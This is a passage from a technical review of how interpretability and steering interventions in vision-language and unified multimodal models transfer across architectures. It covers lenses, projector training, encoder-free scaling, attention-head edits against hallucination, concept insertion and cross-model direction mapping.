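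The autoencoder was trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images, so the result shows that the model's middle layer represented some concepts in similar directions for text and images. For these four features, the evidence on images consists of examples. The systematic scoring used about 1,000 activations per feature but covered only text, so it does not estimate how often the features respond to the wrong image.

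The result also doesn't reveal the architecture. Chen and colleagues found that text features responded to related images in a LLaVA model, which has a separate vision encoder. An encoder-free model could develop the same shared features by its middle layer, after its early layers had processed the image patches.

A newer Anthropic study covers more recent models but says little about images. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer *l*, they calculate how a small change in the vector there affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

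$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ and then by the output vocabulary matrix gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ leaves the activation unchanged. Computing $J_l$ requires gradients through the model, so outsiders can't apply this lens through an API either.

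The main text experiments give good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude represents "spider" in its middle layers without writing the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

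In the one visual example in the paper's introduction, the lens shows Sonnet 4.5 recognising "an image of a face". The introduction doesn't specify whether the model received pixels or a drawing made of text characters, so the example is weak evidence about image input. Anthropic could test image input by showing the model a photograph of a spider, asking how many legs the animal has, and making the same replacement. If the answer changed to 6, the picture's content would have to pass through directions that the model also uses for words.

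Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious when comparing models by the overall similarity of their activations. In the concept vectors they built, the part that the lens could express made up only 6–7% of the variance. Yet replacing that part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector. If this holds for images too, two models could have a high CKA score and still differ in the small component that determines what they report.

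The published depths are hard to compare with those of open models because the paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. It describes the lens as mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. This isn't enough to determine where an image is encoded, because it doesn't show how much processing the image receives before the first numbered layer.

### A small projector on a very large language model

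The adapter-based models in earlier sections mostly have between 2 and 90 billion parameters, so size alone might explain why a proprietary model differs from them. Lee and colleagues built a much larger adapter-based model by connecting the image encoder of Kimi K2.6, which has about 400 million parameters, to GLM-5.2 through a projector with about 50 million. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen and trained only the projector, which has about 0.007% of the system's parameters.

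The training had two stages:

1. The projector learned from 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Another model, Kimi K3, had written the text.
2. Reinforcement learning then used 16,384 mathematics problems presented as images, so that the model could solve them only by reading the picture.

The researchers also connected the encoder to GLM-5.3, Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) and four smaller Qwen3 models. The table gives the scores on MMMU-Pro.

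| Frozen language model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.9% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.3% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | – |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 41.9% |

A small projector can give a very large text model useful vision. The effect of model size is less clear, because the largest models had different training setups from the Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-32B did no better than Qwen3-14B. Lee and colleagues infer from the nearly equal scores of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra that the task, not the language model, limits the scores. But the two systems share an encoder, which could be the limit instead. GLM-5.3 also scored six points higher than GLM-5.2 with the same training recipe, though the generation settings differed.

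Some of the weaknesses come from the projector's training. GLM-5.2, whose projector was trained only on single images, scored 39.6% with images and 37.8% without on questions that required comparing several images. In a separate experiment, training on another 1,000 examples of matching points between images raised accuracy on that task from 26.2% to 56.4%, with the encoder and language model still frozen. The encoder must already have provided much of the necessary information. A proprietary model's poor score on a task is therefore weak evidence of a limit in its architecture.

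Lee and colleagues examined the image tokens inside GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. They describe this as merging in the main text, but report in the appendix that the two groups only partly overlap at the end and remain largely separable.

These results are compatible. Suppose that the two averages share a component of length *r*, and that each also has its own component of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Then

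$$\cos = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + 1}$$

With *r* = 3.2, the cosine is about 0.91, even though the modality-specific components are still completely different. So a high similarity between averages doesn't show that image tokens have become interchangeable with text tokens.

The Jacobian lens could distinguish dogs from cats at GLM-5.2's image tokens from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. This supports Krojer and colleagues' conclusion, from much smaller models, that words appear late under the logit lens partly because of the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues found the first third of Claude hard to read with a similar lens, but they ranked the whole vocabulary, which is much harder than comparing two candidate words, as the GLM test did. GLM-5.2's image tokens have also already passed through an encoder when they reach the first layer.

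Lee and colleagues also edited the image tokens, adding the lens direction for "cat" at the patches showing a dog. They tested 12 images at two layers each. "Cat" became more probable than "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 cases, and the model's written answers changed accordingly. Random directions, the output-vocabulary direction for "cat" and the average difference between the classes each worked in at most one case. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength, although these models answered the original questions correctly.

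All four systems identified the animal, and only the intervention showed that they differed internally. This is direct evidence that behavioural tests can establish little about a model's internals. The result also shows that an editing method can fail to transfer between adapter-based models, even when they share an encoder. Size might be the reason, but GLM and Qwen3 also differ in pretraining and in the details of reinforcement learning. Most of the main training runs used a single random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

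The study can't show how a natively trained model of the same size works. GLM-5.2's language layers learned only from text, so the projector had to produce vectors that these layers could already use. A native model's layers change in response to images throughout training. Such a model may have no encoder to supply "dog" at the input, and it could put visual information in places or directions that no text-only model uses. GLM-5.2 is good evidence that some findings from small adapters hold at frontier scale, but it can stand in for a proprietary model only if that model has a similar design.

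### Open models as stand-ins

Since the design of a proprietary model may be unknown, testing a finding on a varied set of open models is more useful than testing it on a single stand-in. Ten close relatives of LLaVA share much of the same structure and training, so agreement among them is weak evidence about an encoder-free model. LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision, Chameleon and Gemma-4 12B differ in their image front end, token type, training history and the place where images enter. A finding that holds in all four is more likely to hold in Claude or Gemini than one tested only on LLaVA's relatives, even if none of the four closely resembles either model.

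It is reasonable to guess that a finding about function holds in a proprietary transformer, but much riskier to guess this of a finding about location, such as Chameleon's reliance on its end-of-image token.

Open models can also show that a mechanism is possible, though not how common it is. A developer could check many findings from open models on its own model with modest effort. For instance, it could repeat Serra and colleagues' knockouts and report only the relative changes in score, which would reveal little about the architecture.

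### Whether frontier models will drop the encoder

If frontier developers are moving away from separate encoders, results from LLaVA will become less informative about their models. Two scaling studies are relevant here, and at first they seem to disagree.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. They compared models that take raw image patches with models that have an encoder, and trained every part from scratch. In the fitted laws, loss falls with compute as $C^{-0.0492}$ without an encoder and $C^{-0.0494}$ with one. In both cases, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory.

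*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* found a clear disadvantage for encoder-free models, but it compared them with models whose encoder was pretrained. At 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the largest budget in the main comparison, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on image-text data. Together, the two studies suggest that the encoder's advantage comes mainly from pretraining. Ge and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and randomly initialized encoders also supports this.

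In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, starting from a pretrained language model gave only a temporary advantage. With enough training, their encoder-free model trained from scratch could match one that started from a 1B-parameter language model. On image captions, this took fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens.

The gap between models with and without a pretrained encoder also narrows as compute increases. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* predicts that the two will reach the same loss at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². Training smaller models for longer, as developers often do to make them cheaper to run, raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. The predicted crossover comes first for science and mathematics material, then for charts, and considerably later for captions, printed text and screenshots of software.

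These are extrapolations, and they are sensitive to small errors. The study fits each design with $L = E + KC^{-\gamma}$ and assumes the same *E* for both. The two curves therefore meet at

$$C^{*} = \left(\frac{K_{\text{free}}}{K_{\text{based}}}\right)^{1/(\gamma_{\text{free}}-\gamma_{\text{based}})}$$

The exponents are 0.378 and 0.300, so the power outside the brackets is about 13. With the exponents unchanged, a 10% error in the ratio of the two *K* values would move the crossover by a factor of about 3.4. The study also kept the encoder at about 400 million parameters while the language model grew, whereas a developer could enlarge both.

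Even with an error of that size, the crossover would be far below the compute of current frontier models. Kimi K2.5 used about 10²⁵ FLOPs by the study's estimate, more than a thousand times the predicted crossover. Yet it uses an encoder, as do most of the Gemma 4 models. Developers may keep an encoder because it already works, because they can reuse it across models, or because their users need the model to read documents and screens accurately, a task for which the predicted crossover comes at higher compute.

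Some developers have already dropped the encoder from large models, as in Gemma-4 12B and Inkling. More will probably do so when they train new models from scratch, but this prediction doesn't include a date for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Developers that add vision to an existing text model have less reason to change, since a pretrained encoder and a small projector are much cheaper than another full training run. A matched comparison at 10²² FLOPs would test the predicted crossover directly and would need only ten times the largest compute budget the study used for image-text data.

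## Interventions tried on more than one architecture

Any intervention on a model's internals has a target, such as a token position, a layer, a set of attention heads or a direction in activation space. In another model, the same target may be missing or do something else. Researchers have tried interventions on all four kinds of target in more than one model. But most of these models have a separate image encoder, so the results show more about how adapter-based models differ from each other than about encoder-free models.

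### Token positions

An intervention on a specific token position can fail completely when copied to another design, as Serra and colleagues found when they patched the end-of-image token in LLaVA. Positions described by their role transferred better, at least between two adapter-based models. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, an early vision-language model from Alibaba, to study hallucination, in which a model reports something that the picture does not contain. They measured hallucination with POPE and CHAIR. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about absent objects. In its hardest version, the adversarial split, the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture in other images. CHAIR counts the captions that mention absent objects.

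| Attention blocked | POPE accuracy, LLaVA-1.5 | POPE accuracy, Qwen-VL-Chat | Captions with absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with absent objects, Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 80.5% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Answer reading from image | 79.7% | 80.9% | 62.4% | 78.4% |
| Question reading from image | 48.9% | 50.6% | – | – |

The POPE figures are for the adversarial split, where guessing scores 50%. In both models, yes-or-no answers depend on what the question tokens read from the image, as Zhang and colleagues found in other LLaVA models. Captions in both models depend much more on the answer tokens reading the image directly. Gemma-4 12B would need a different approach because its usual layout puts the question before the image.

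### Attention heads against hallucination

Qian and colleagues then designed an intervention called AllPath, which edits heads on both routes. It uses two scores to choose the heads.

The text-to-text score measures how much a head favours correct words over wrong ones. Let *x* be the vector at the answer position before a layer, and *H* what one head in that layer adds to it. For a set of words *B*, the head's effect is

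$$\Delta(B) = \log \sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid x + H) \;-\; \log \sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid x)$$

The probabilities come from the logit lens. The score is the average effect on correct words minus the average effect on wrong words:

$$S_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(B^{+})] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta(B^{-})]$$

The image-to-text score measures whether a head attends to the right part of the picture when the text first mentions an object:

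$$S_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in \text{object}} A_i\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{absent}}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in \text{image}} A_i\Bigr]$$

Here $A_i$ is the head's attention to image token *i*. A head scores well if it attends strongly to an object that is present and weakly to the image when the object is absent.

For yes-or-no questions, AllPath doubles the output of the 20 heads with the highest text-to-text scores and the 10 with the highest image-to-text scores. It sets the output of the 20 heads with the lowest text-to-text scores to zero. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these edits affect at most 50 of 1,024 heads. Captioning requires more edits. On that task, AllPath reduced the share of captions that mention objects absent from the image from 52.2% to 26.6%.

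Qian and colleagues adjusted the method for other models. Heads in Qwen-VL-Chat spread their attention over most of the image, so the second term of the image-to-text score would have favoured heads that don't attend to the image. They removed that term, and the share of captions mentioning objects not in the image fell from 43.4% to 34.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has five times as many heads as LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they edited five times as many. They tested the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL only on POPE.

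They also recalculated the scores in each model, so the heads themselves did not have to transfer. Reusing one model's heads in another would probably have failed, because the rankings depend heavily on the task even within LLaVA. The text-to-text rankings from different sets of yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.82 to 0.84, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when the questions became multiple-choice.

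AllPath raised POPE accuracy in all four models. On the adversarial split, however, the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B was only 0.1 points, or about 3 of 3,000 questions. The accuracy figures also hide a change in the type of error. Let *p* be the share of present objects to which a model answers "yes", and *a* the share of absent objects. Since half of the questions concern each kind,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p + 1 - a}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p + a}$$

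The study reports accuracy and $F_1$, a score that combines precision and recall, so we can solve for *p* and *a*. The table gives the results for the adversarial split before and after the intervention.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.9% → 82.8% | 76% → 79% | 15% → 13% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 80.5% → 82.4% | 73% → 78% | 12% → 13% |
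| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.5% → 86.6% | 76% → 84% | 5% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% → 85.7% | 76% → 86% | 5% → 14% |

The method, which is meant to reduce hallucination, reduced false "yes" answers in LLaVA. It instead made the newer Qwen2.5-VL models answer "yes" more often in general, so they missed fewer objects but reported absent ones more than twice as often. Their accuracy improved, even though they hallucinated more by this measure.

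Editing too many heads might be the cause. When Qian and colleagues doubled the number of text-to-text heads edited in LLaVA, its false "yes" answers rose to 24% by the same calculation, and the accuracy gain on the adversarial split shrank from 1.9 to 0.3 points. The best number of heads to edit probably varies between models, so scaling it with the total number of heads is only a starting guess.

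PAI, an earlier method in the same comparison, strengthens attention to the image. On a multiple-choice version of POPE, it raised LLaVA's accuracy by 3.2 to 5.2 points but lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's by 3.9 points on every split. PAI also reduced hallucination in Qwen-VL-Chat's captions, but it cut them to little more than a third of their usual length, which left fewer opportunities for errors.

All of these models are adapter-based. Chameleon would be a harder test, because the image-to-text score measures attention to an object's patches and would not capture attention to the end-of-image token.

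### The layer where a new concept can enter

An edit at a given layer can have different effects even in matched models, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues found when they filtered fine detail out of image vectors. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied unified models, which both understand and generate images, to find the layer at which to insert a new concept so that a model could use it for both tasks.

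The concepts were 56 three-dimensional objects with invented names such as "brindolt", in seven groups of eight. One method changes no weights:

1. Show the model pictures of an object and average its image-token vectors at a chosen layer to get *v*.
2. Run a short text containing the invented name and average the vectors over the name's tokens to get *t*.
3. Subtract the group averages $\bar v$ and $\bar t$, which leaves $v'$ and $t'$.
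4. Ask the model to draw "a photo of a brindolt", and shift the name's vector at that layer so that it points towards the picture's vector:

$$t_{\text{new}} = \bar{t} + \lVert t' \rVert \, \frac{v'}{\lVert v' \rVert}$$

The edit keeps the length of $t'$ and changes only its direction. The researchers scored each drawing by using the image encoder DINOv2 to pick the matching object from 24 candidates. They also trained small LoRA adapters to bring the name and picture vectors together at a given layer. The table shows how often BAGEL, which has 28 layers, drew the right object.

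| Layer | Activation edit | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | – |
| 3 | 53% | 60% |
| 7 | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 37% | 80% |
| 14 | 4% | 81% |
| 21 | 3% | 35% |
| 27 | 4% | 12% |

The unedited model scored 4%, so the activation edit had no effect at layer 14, where the adapter worked best. The best layer therefore depends on the kind of edit as well as the model. The adapter may work at a deeper layer than the activation edit because training towards a target at layer 14 can also change earlier layers.

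The activation edit made the concept only partly usable for understanding. In the group of concepts tested this way, the edit at layer 7 let BAGEL choose the right name from four options for 90% of pictures, but without the options it predicted the start of the name no better than chance. Training BAGEL to caption pictures with the name let it predict the start without options, and it could then often draw the object too.

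Qiu and colleagues also found a measure that predicted how well a concept learned through one task would work in the other. It tests whether the name's vector is closest to the right object's vector, and its rank correlation with success was 0.68 across 36 versions of BAGEL. But when they trained a version to maximise this measure after the last layer, the measure became perfect and success did not improve, so a measure that predicts success is not always the right one to change.

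### Four unified models compared

They then applied the activation edit to three more unified models, using 12 concepts and 12 candidates for each. As a control, they shifted the invented name's activation towards a real word, such as "elephant", instead of a picture.

| Model | How it reads pictures | Unedited | Best result with pictures | Result with a real word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (7B) | Semantic encoder | 4% | 58%, layer 7 of 28 | – |
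| Janus-Pro-1B | Semantic encoder | 5% | 58%, layer 2 of 24 | 63% |
| Lumina-DiMOO-8B | Codes trained to rebuild images | 10% | 17% | 66% |
| Omni-Diffusion-7B | Codes trained to rebuild images | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The edit works in the early layers of BAGEL and Janus-Pro and has lost most or all of its effect by about halfway through each model. The best layer comes earlier in Janus-Pro. The Janus-Pro layer tested nearest to the relative depth of BAGEL's best layer scored 28%, so using that depth would have lost about half of the effect.

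The exact peak in BAGEL is uncertain because the scores at layers 3 and 7 have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, and layer 3 worked better in the first group of concepts. Layer 3 in BAGEL is at nearly the same relative depth as layer 2 in Janus-Pro, so the evidence that the peaks differ is weaker than the evidence that the intervention loses its effect by mid-depth in both models.

The null results in Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion are informative because the control confirmed that the edit could change what both models drew. Vectors taken from pictures had no clear effect at any layer tested, and making the edit up to five times stronger at one layer in each model did not help much.

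Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edit needs a semantic image encoder, which only BAGEL and Janus-Pro have. They call this comparison observational because the models also differ in size, language model and method of generation. Only the two models where the edit failed use discrete diffusion, which generates by filling in masked tokens over many steps. Chameleon and Emu3 could help separate these explanations, since they use reconstruction codes but generate tokens in order. If the edit worked in either, reconstruction codes alone could not explain the failures.

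### One selection rule, two reading points

A procedure for finding a target may still work when the target itself moves. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Unified VLMs*, tested one such procedure on Janus-1.3B and Muddit, a discrete diffusion model. (This is a different group from the Luo and colleagues who studied task vectors.) Their method builds on classifier-free guidance, which runs a model with and without the prompt and pushes the output away from the run without it. They score each head by how much its activation differs between the two runs:

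$$\delta = \lVert h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}} \rVert_2$$

They then change the response of selected heads:

$$h_{\text{with}} \leftarrow h_{\text{without}} + s\,(h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}})$$

A value of *s* below 1 weakens the head's response to the prompt, and a value above 1 strengthens it. For image generation, the researchers weakened the lowest-scoring heads, on the theory that these heads mostly add noise.

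The formula is the same for both models, but *h* is the output of each attention head in Janus and the head's value vectors in Muddit. In Janus, the edit happens once, while the model processes the prompt. In Muddit, it happens at every generation step, with a new selection of heads each time. Luo and colleagues do not report trying the same definition of *h* in both models, so it's unclear whether different definitions were necessary.

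The procedure improved image generation in both models. On 30,000 prompts, it lowered FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 20.9 to 16.3 in Muddit and from 10.5 to 9.9 in Janus. But most of the low-scoring heads were in late layers in Muddit and early layers in Janus, so using their locations in one model to choose which heads to edit in the other would have targeted the wrong layers.

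The benefit also seems to depend more on the layers than on the exact heads. On the animal pictures used to choose the settings, editing all heads in the relevant layers gave an FID of 30.7 in Muddit and 26.6 in Janus, compared with 30.4 and 26.0 for the heads chosen by score. Editing random heads gave a much worse FID of 39.3 in Muddit and had almost no effect in Janus, where the FID was 27.1, compared with 27.3 without the edit.

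To reduce hallucination, Luo and colleagues started from visual contrastive decoding, an existing method that compares the model's output on an image with its output on a noisy copy. In Janus, this raised average POPE accuracy from 82.8% to 85.9%, and then strengthening 20 high-scoring heads raised it to 86.5%. On the adversarial split, strengthening the heads added only 0.2 points. By the same calculation as for AllPath, false "yes" answers on that split rose from 9% to 12%, so the small gain again came from missing fewer objects.

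In Muddit, strengthening the heads gave no improvement over contrastive decoding. Luo and colleagues note that Muddit performs poorly on these tests and that contrastive decoding barely helps it. The selection procedure also failed to find a stable set of heads in Muddit's later generation steps. When Muddit described pictures, the average correlation between the head rankings for different images fell from 0.97 at the first step to 0.67 at the last. In Janus, it was 0.96.

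Like Chameleon, Muddit represents images as discrete codes, so the test on Muddit is the closest in this group of studies to a test on Chameleon. None of the studies tests hallucination or safety steering on Chameleon, Emu3 or an encoder-free model.

### Directions before and after fine-tuning

Although a steering direction is tied to one model's coordinates, it can still connect a model with its own fine-tuned versions. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned LLaVA on data about places, colours or sentiments. They ran the same pictures through the original and fine-tuned models and grouped the original vectors into concepts. For each concept *k*, they calculated the average change over its set of examples $A_k$:

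$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m)$$

Here $a_m$ is the original model's vector for example *m*, and $b_m$ is the fine-tuned model's. Adding $\Delta_k$ to an original concept usually brought it closer to its fine-tuned counterpart, as measured by the words the two vectors decoded to. The shift worked better when the individual changes pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.65 for fine-tuning on colours.

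The subtraction makes sense only because the two models share most of their weights and coordinates. The experiment shows transfer across fine-tuning, which is a much smaller change than a new architecture.

Khayatan and colleagues also built new directions in three adapter-based models to change gendered words in captions to neutral ones, such as "man" to "person". They compared a single direction for all captions with separate directions for each concept. The table gives the share of gendered captions that became neutral.

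| Model | Gendered captions | Single direction | Directions for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 29% | 80% |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 14% | 32% |

The recipe worked to some extent in all three models, but the advantage that separate directions had in LLaVA mostly disappeared in Idefics2. All the directions used the same strength setting, so adjusting that setting for each model might narrow the gap.

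The safety intervention used the difference between a model's activations for a harmful request given as text alone and for the same request given with an image. Models often refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful combinations of text and images. In Qwen2-VL, adding the resulting direction reduced harmful answers from 45 to 5 out of 100. The paper states that the model stayed useful, but its main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests. The method depends on a gap in safety between text and images, so it may have little effect in a natively multimodal model that treats the two more equally.

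### The same kind of direction in six models

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) applied the usual steering method to six adapter-based models. For each concept, they built a direction from the last position's vectors for 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They then checked whether adding the direction on other inputs made the model mention the concept. The table shows the success rate at the best layer.

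| Model | Object | Visual style | Emotion | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 22% | 79% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 29% | 56% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 56% | 67% | 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 40% | 12% | 73% | 28% |
| Gemma3-4B | 60% | 15% | 90% | 30% |
| Gemma3-27B | 64% | 20% | 87% | 36% |

Emotions were easiest to induce in five of the six models. Visual style had the lowest success rate in four models, although the paper describes abstract concepts as the main bottleneck.

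The choice of layer matters most for objects, whose directions worked in only a few layers in every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal success in all layers, objects averaged 0.07, compared with 0.34 for emotions and 0.43 for abstract concepts. Deng and colleagues found similar layer patterns in the two sizes of Gemma 3 but different ones across model families, so the best layer in one family is a poor guide to the best layer in another. They attribute these patterns to structure and training, whose effects we cannot separate using these six models.

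These directions had some effect in all six models, whereas Lee and colleagues' "cat" direction worked in GLM-5.2 but almost never in smaller Qwen3 models. This may be because Lee and colleagues edited image tokens, while Deng and colleagues took their directions from the last position. That would fit the earlier evidence that images and text share more at text positions than at image tokens. But the two studies also used different models and different ways of finding directions, which could explain the difference instead.

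## Building interventions that survive a change of architecture

When an intervention worked in more than one model, researchers had usually identified its heads, layers or directions separately for each one. Repeating this search is one of four strategies for handling a change of architecture. The strategies differ in what they keep the same and in how much control over the new model they require.

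| Strategy | What stays the same | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search | The procedure for finding the target | The new model's activations and labelled examples |
| Map the direction | The direction, after translation | Inputs or words that match between the two models |
| Share an interface | The words or features that describe the edit | Control over how the projector learns |
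| Retrain the model | The edit and its target | Control over the model's weights |

### Repeating the search in each model

Research on language models already has a standard workflow for interventions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into locating the components behind a behaviour and then steering them. The survey lists six families of methods for locating components, including probing, gradient scores and circuit discovery. Most of these could also work at image positions, which have the same residual stream, attention heads and MLPs as text positions.

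The strategy assumes that some part of the new model does the same job and that the search can find it. The second assumption is harder to meet. For example, AllPath's image-to-text score would probably miss the important heads in Chameleon.

A search can also find the right information but choose a poor direction for editing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses of a direction in three language models. They built a family of directions

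$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. A small λ favours directions that separate the groups cleanly, while a very large λ gives $\Delta\mu$ itself.

Suppose that a model's activations for photographs with and without a dog differ on average by 1 along each of two axes, and that the variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The mean difference is (1, 1). The best linear detector points along (1/9, 1) because it gives less weight to the noisier axis, but the model's later layers may use both axes.

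In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, steering with the best detection direction changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference, when the side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. These tests used only text, but the argument applies to image tokens too. A search for a place to edit should therefore rank candidates by the effects of editing them, and use classifiers only to choose which candidates to test.

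### Translating a direction between language models

A steering direction from one model is meaningless in another model's coordinates, but a map between the two spaces might translate it. The usual method is to run models *A* and *B* on the same inputs, record their activations, and fit

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Adding a direction $\delta$ in model $A$ corresponds to adding $M\delta$ in model $B$, because the constant $b$ cancels. The method assumes that both models represent the concept and that a linear map fitted on ordinary inputs also holds for that concept.

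Early tests mostly transferred directions between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted maps on output-vocabulary vectors and used them to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. In most cases, the transferred vectors' effects followed the same trends as those of the original vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted maps on activations and transferred directions from small models to larger ones.

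Sadeghi and Becker ran a harder test with three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. Steering with a translated mean-difference direction had 44–93% of the effect of steering with the target model's own. Translated probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Detecting a concept thus seems to transfer better than steering it, though some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than the neutral ones.

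Another large comparison is less encouraging. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Ayushi Agarwal tested all 20 ordered pairs of five language models. Translated directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline, and their advantage was not statistically significant. With the baseline that high, the score is weak evidence of what the translation contributes. It also measures only whether an effect occurs, not how large it is.

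### Translating a direction into a vision-language model

Researchers have now tried this on multimodal models as well. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved directions from language models into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL. They matched the two models by words instead of activations. For each word *t*, with output-vocabulary vector $u_t$, they used the Jacobian lens to calculate the direction at layer *l* that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word:

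$$v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$$

In Qwen3-VL, they calculated these directions for the image patches at the end of the encoder. They stacked the centred vectors for 1,446 words in two matrices, *X* for the language model and *Y* for Qwen3-VL, and found the rotation that best aligns them:

$$R = UV^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma V^{\top} = Y^{\top}X$$

A general linear map can stretch some axes more than others, but *R* preserves lengths and angles within the subspace where it matches the two models. Murphy and Brostow added $R(v_{\text{elephant}} - v_{\text{dog}})$ to the patches to turn a dog into an elephant. The words they used to fit *R* did not include the test objects.

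The table shows results for pictures made of two photographs side by side. The edit applied to one half, and it succeeded if Qwen3-VL-2B reported the new object only in that half.

| Change to one half | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Direction from a rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0% |
| Direction from a language model | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL's own direction | 100% |
| Real photograph of the new object | 90% |

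This is strong evidence of transfer from text to images, but it covers only 12 object classes. The edit also sometimes makes the model give the new word regardless of the picture. Murphy and Brostow tested the edit on whole images that did not contain the old object, and the model still named the new one in 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images.

A rotation might be enough because transformers normalise the length of each vector before they process it. A rotation can be undone by changing the weights that follow, whereas stretching one axis would change which vectors the model treats as equally long. As Murphy and Brostow acknowledge, this explains only why angles are meaningful within one model, not why two models should arrange their words at similar angles.

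The agreement is also much weaker for some models. In image classifiers trained without any text, directions from language models had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which have no output tied to meanings, showed no convincing alignment. Chameleon and Gemma-4 12B produce words, so one could calculate the necessary directions in both, but no one seems to have published a transfer into either model.

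A map between models can also be fitted on images. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) translated directions for six emotions between vision-language models, using maps fitted on neutral faces or on 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. For pairs that included Ministral-3, the translated text directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.18–0.29 with the target model's own directions, yet they still steered it selectively. Low similarity therefore doesn't rule out a useful translation.

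*Viscot-steer* (2026) handles models of different widths in another way, by resampling a vector to the new length as if it were a sound signal. The theoretical basis for this is weak because the order of a model's coordinates is arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with the matching weights, would change the resampled vector but not the model's behaviour. A control with shuffled coordinates would show whether the method relies on something that the two models happen to share.

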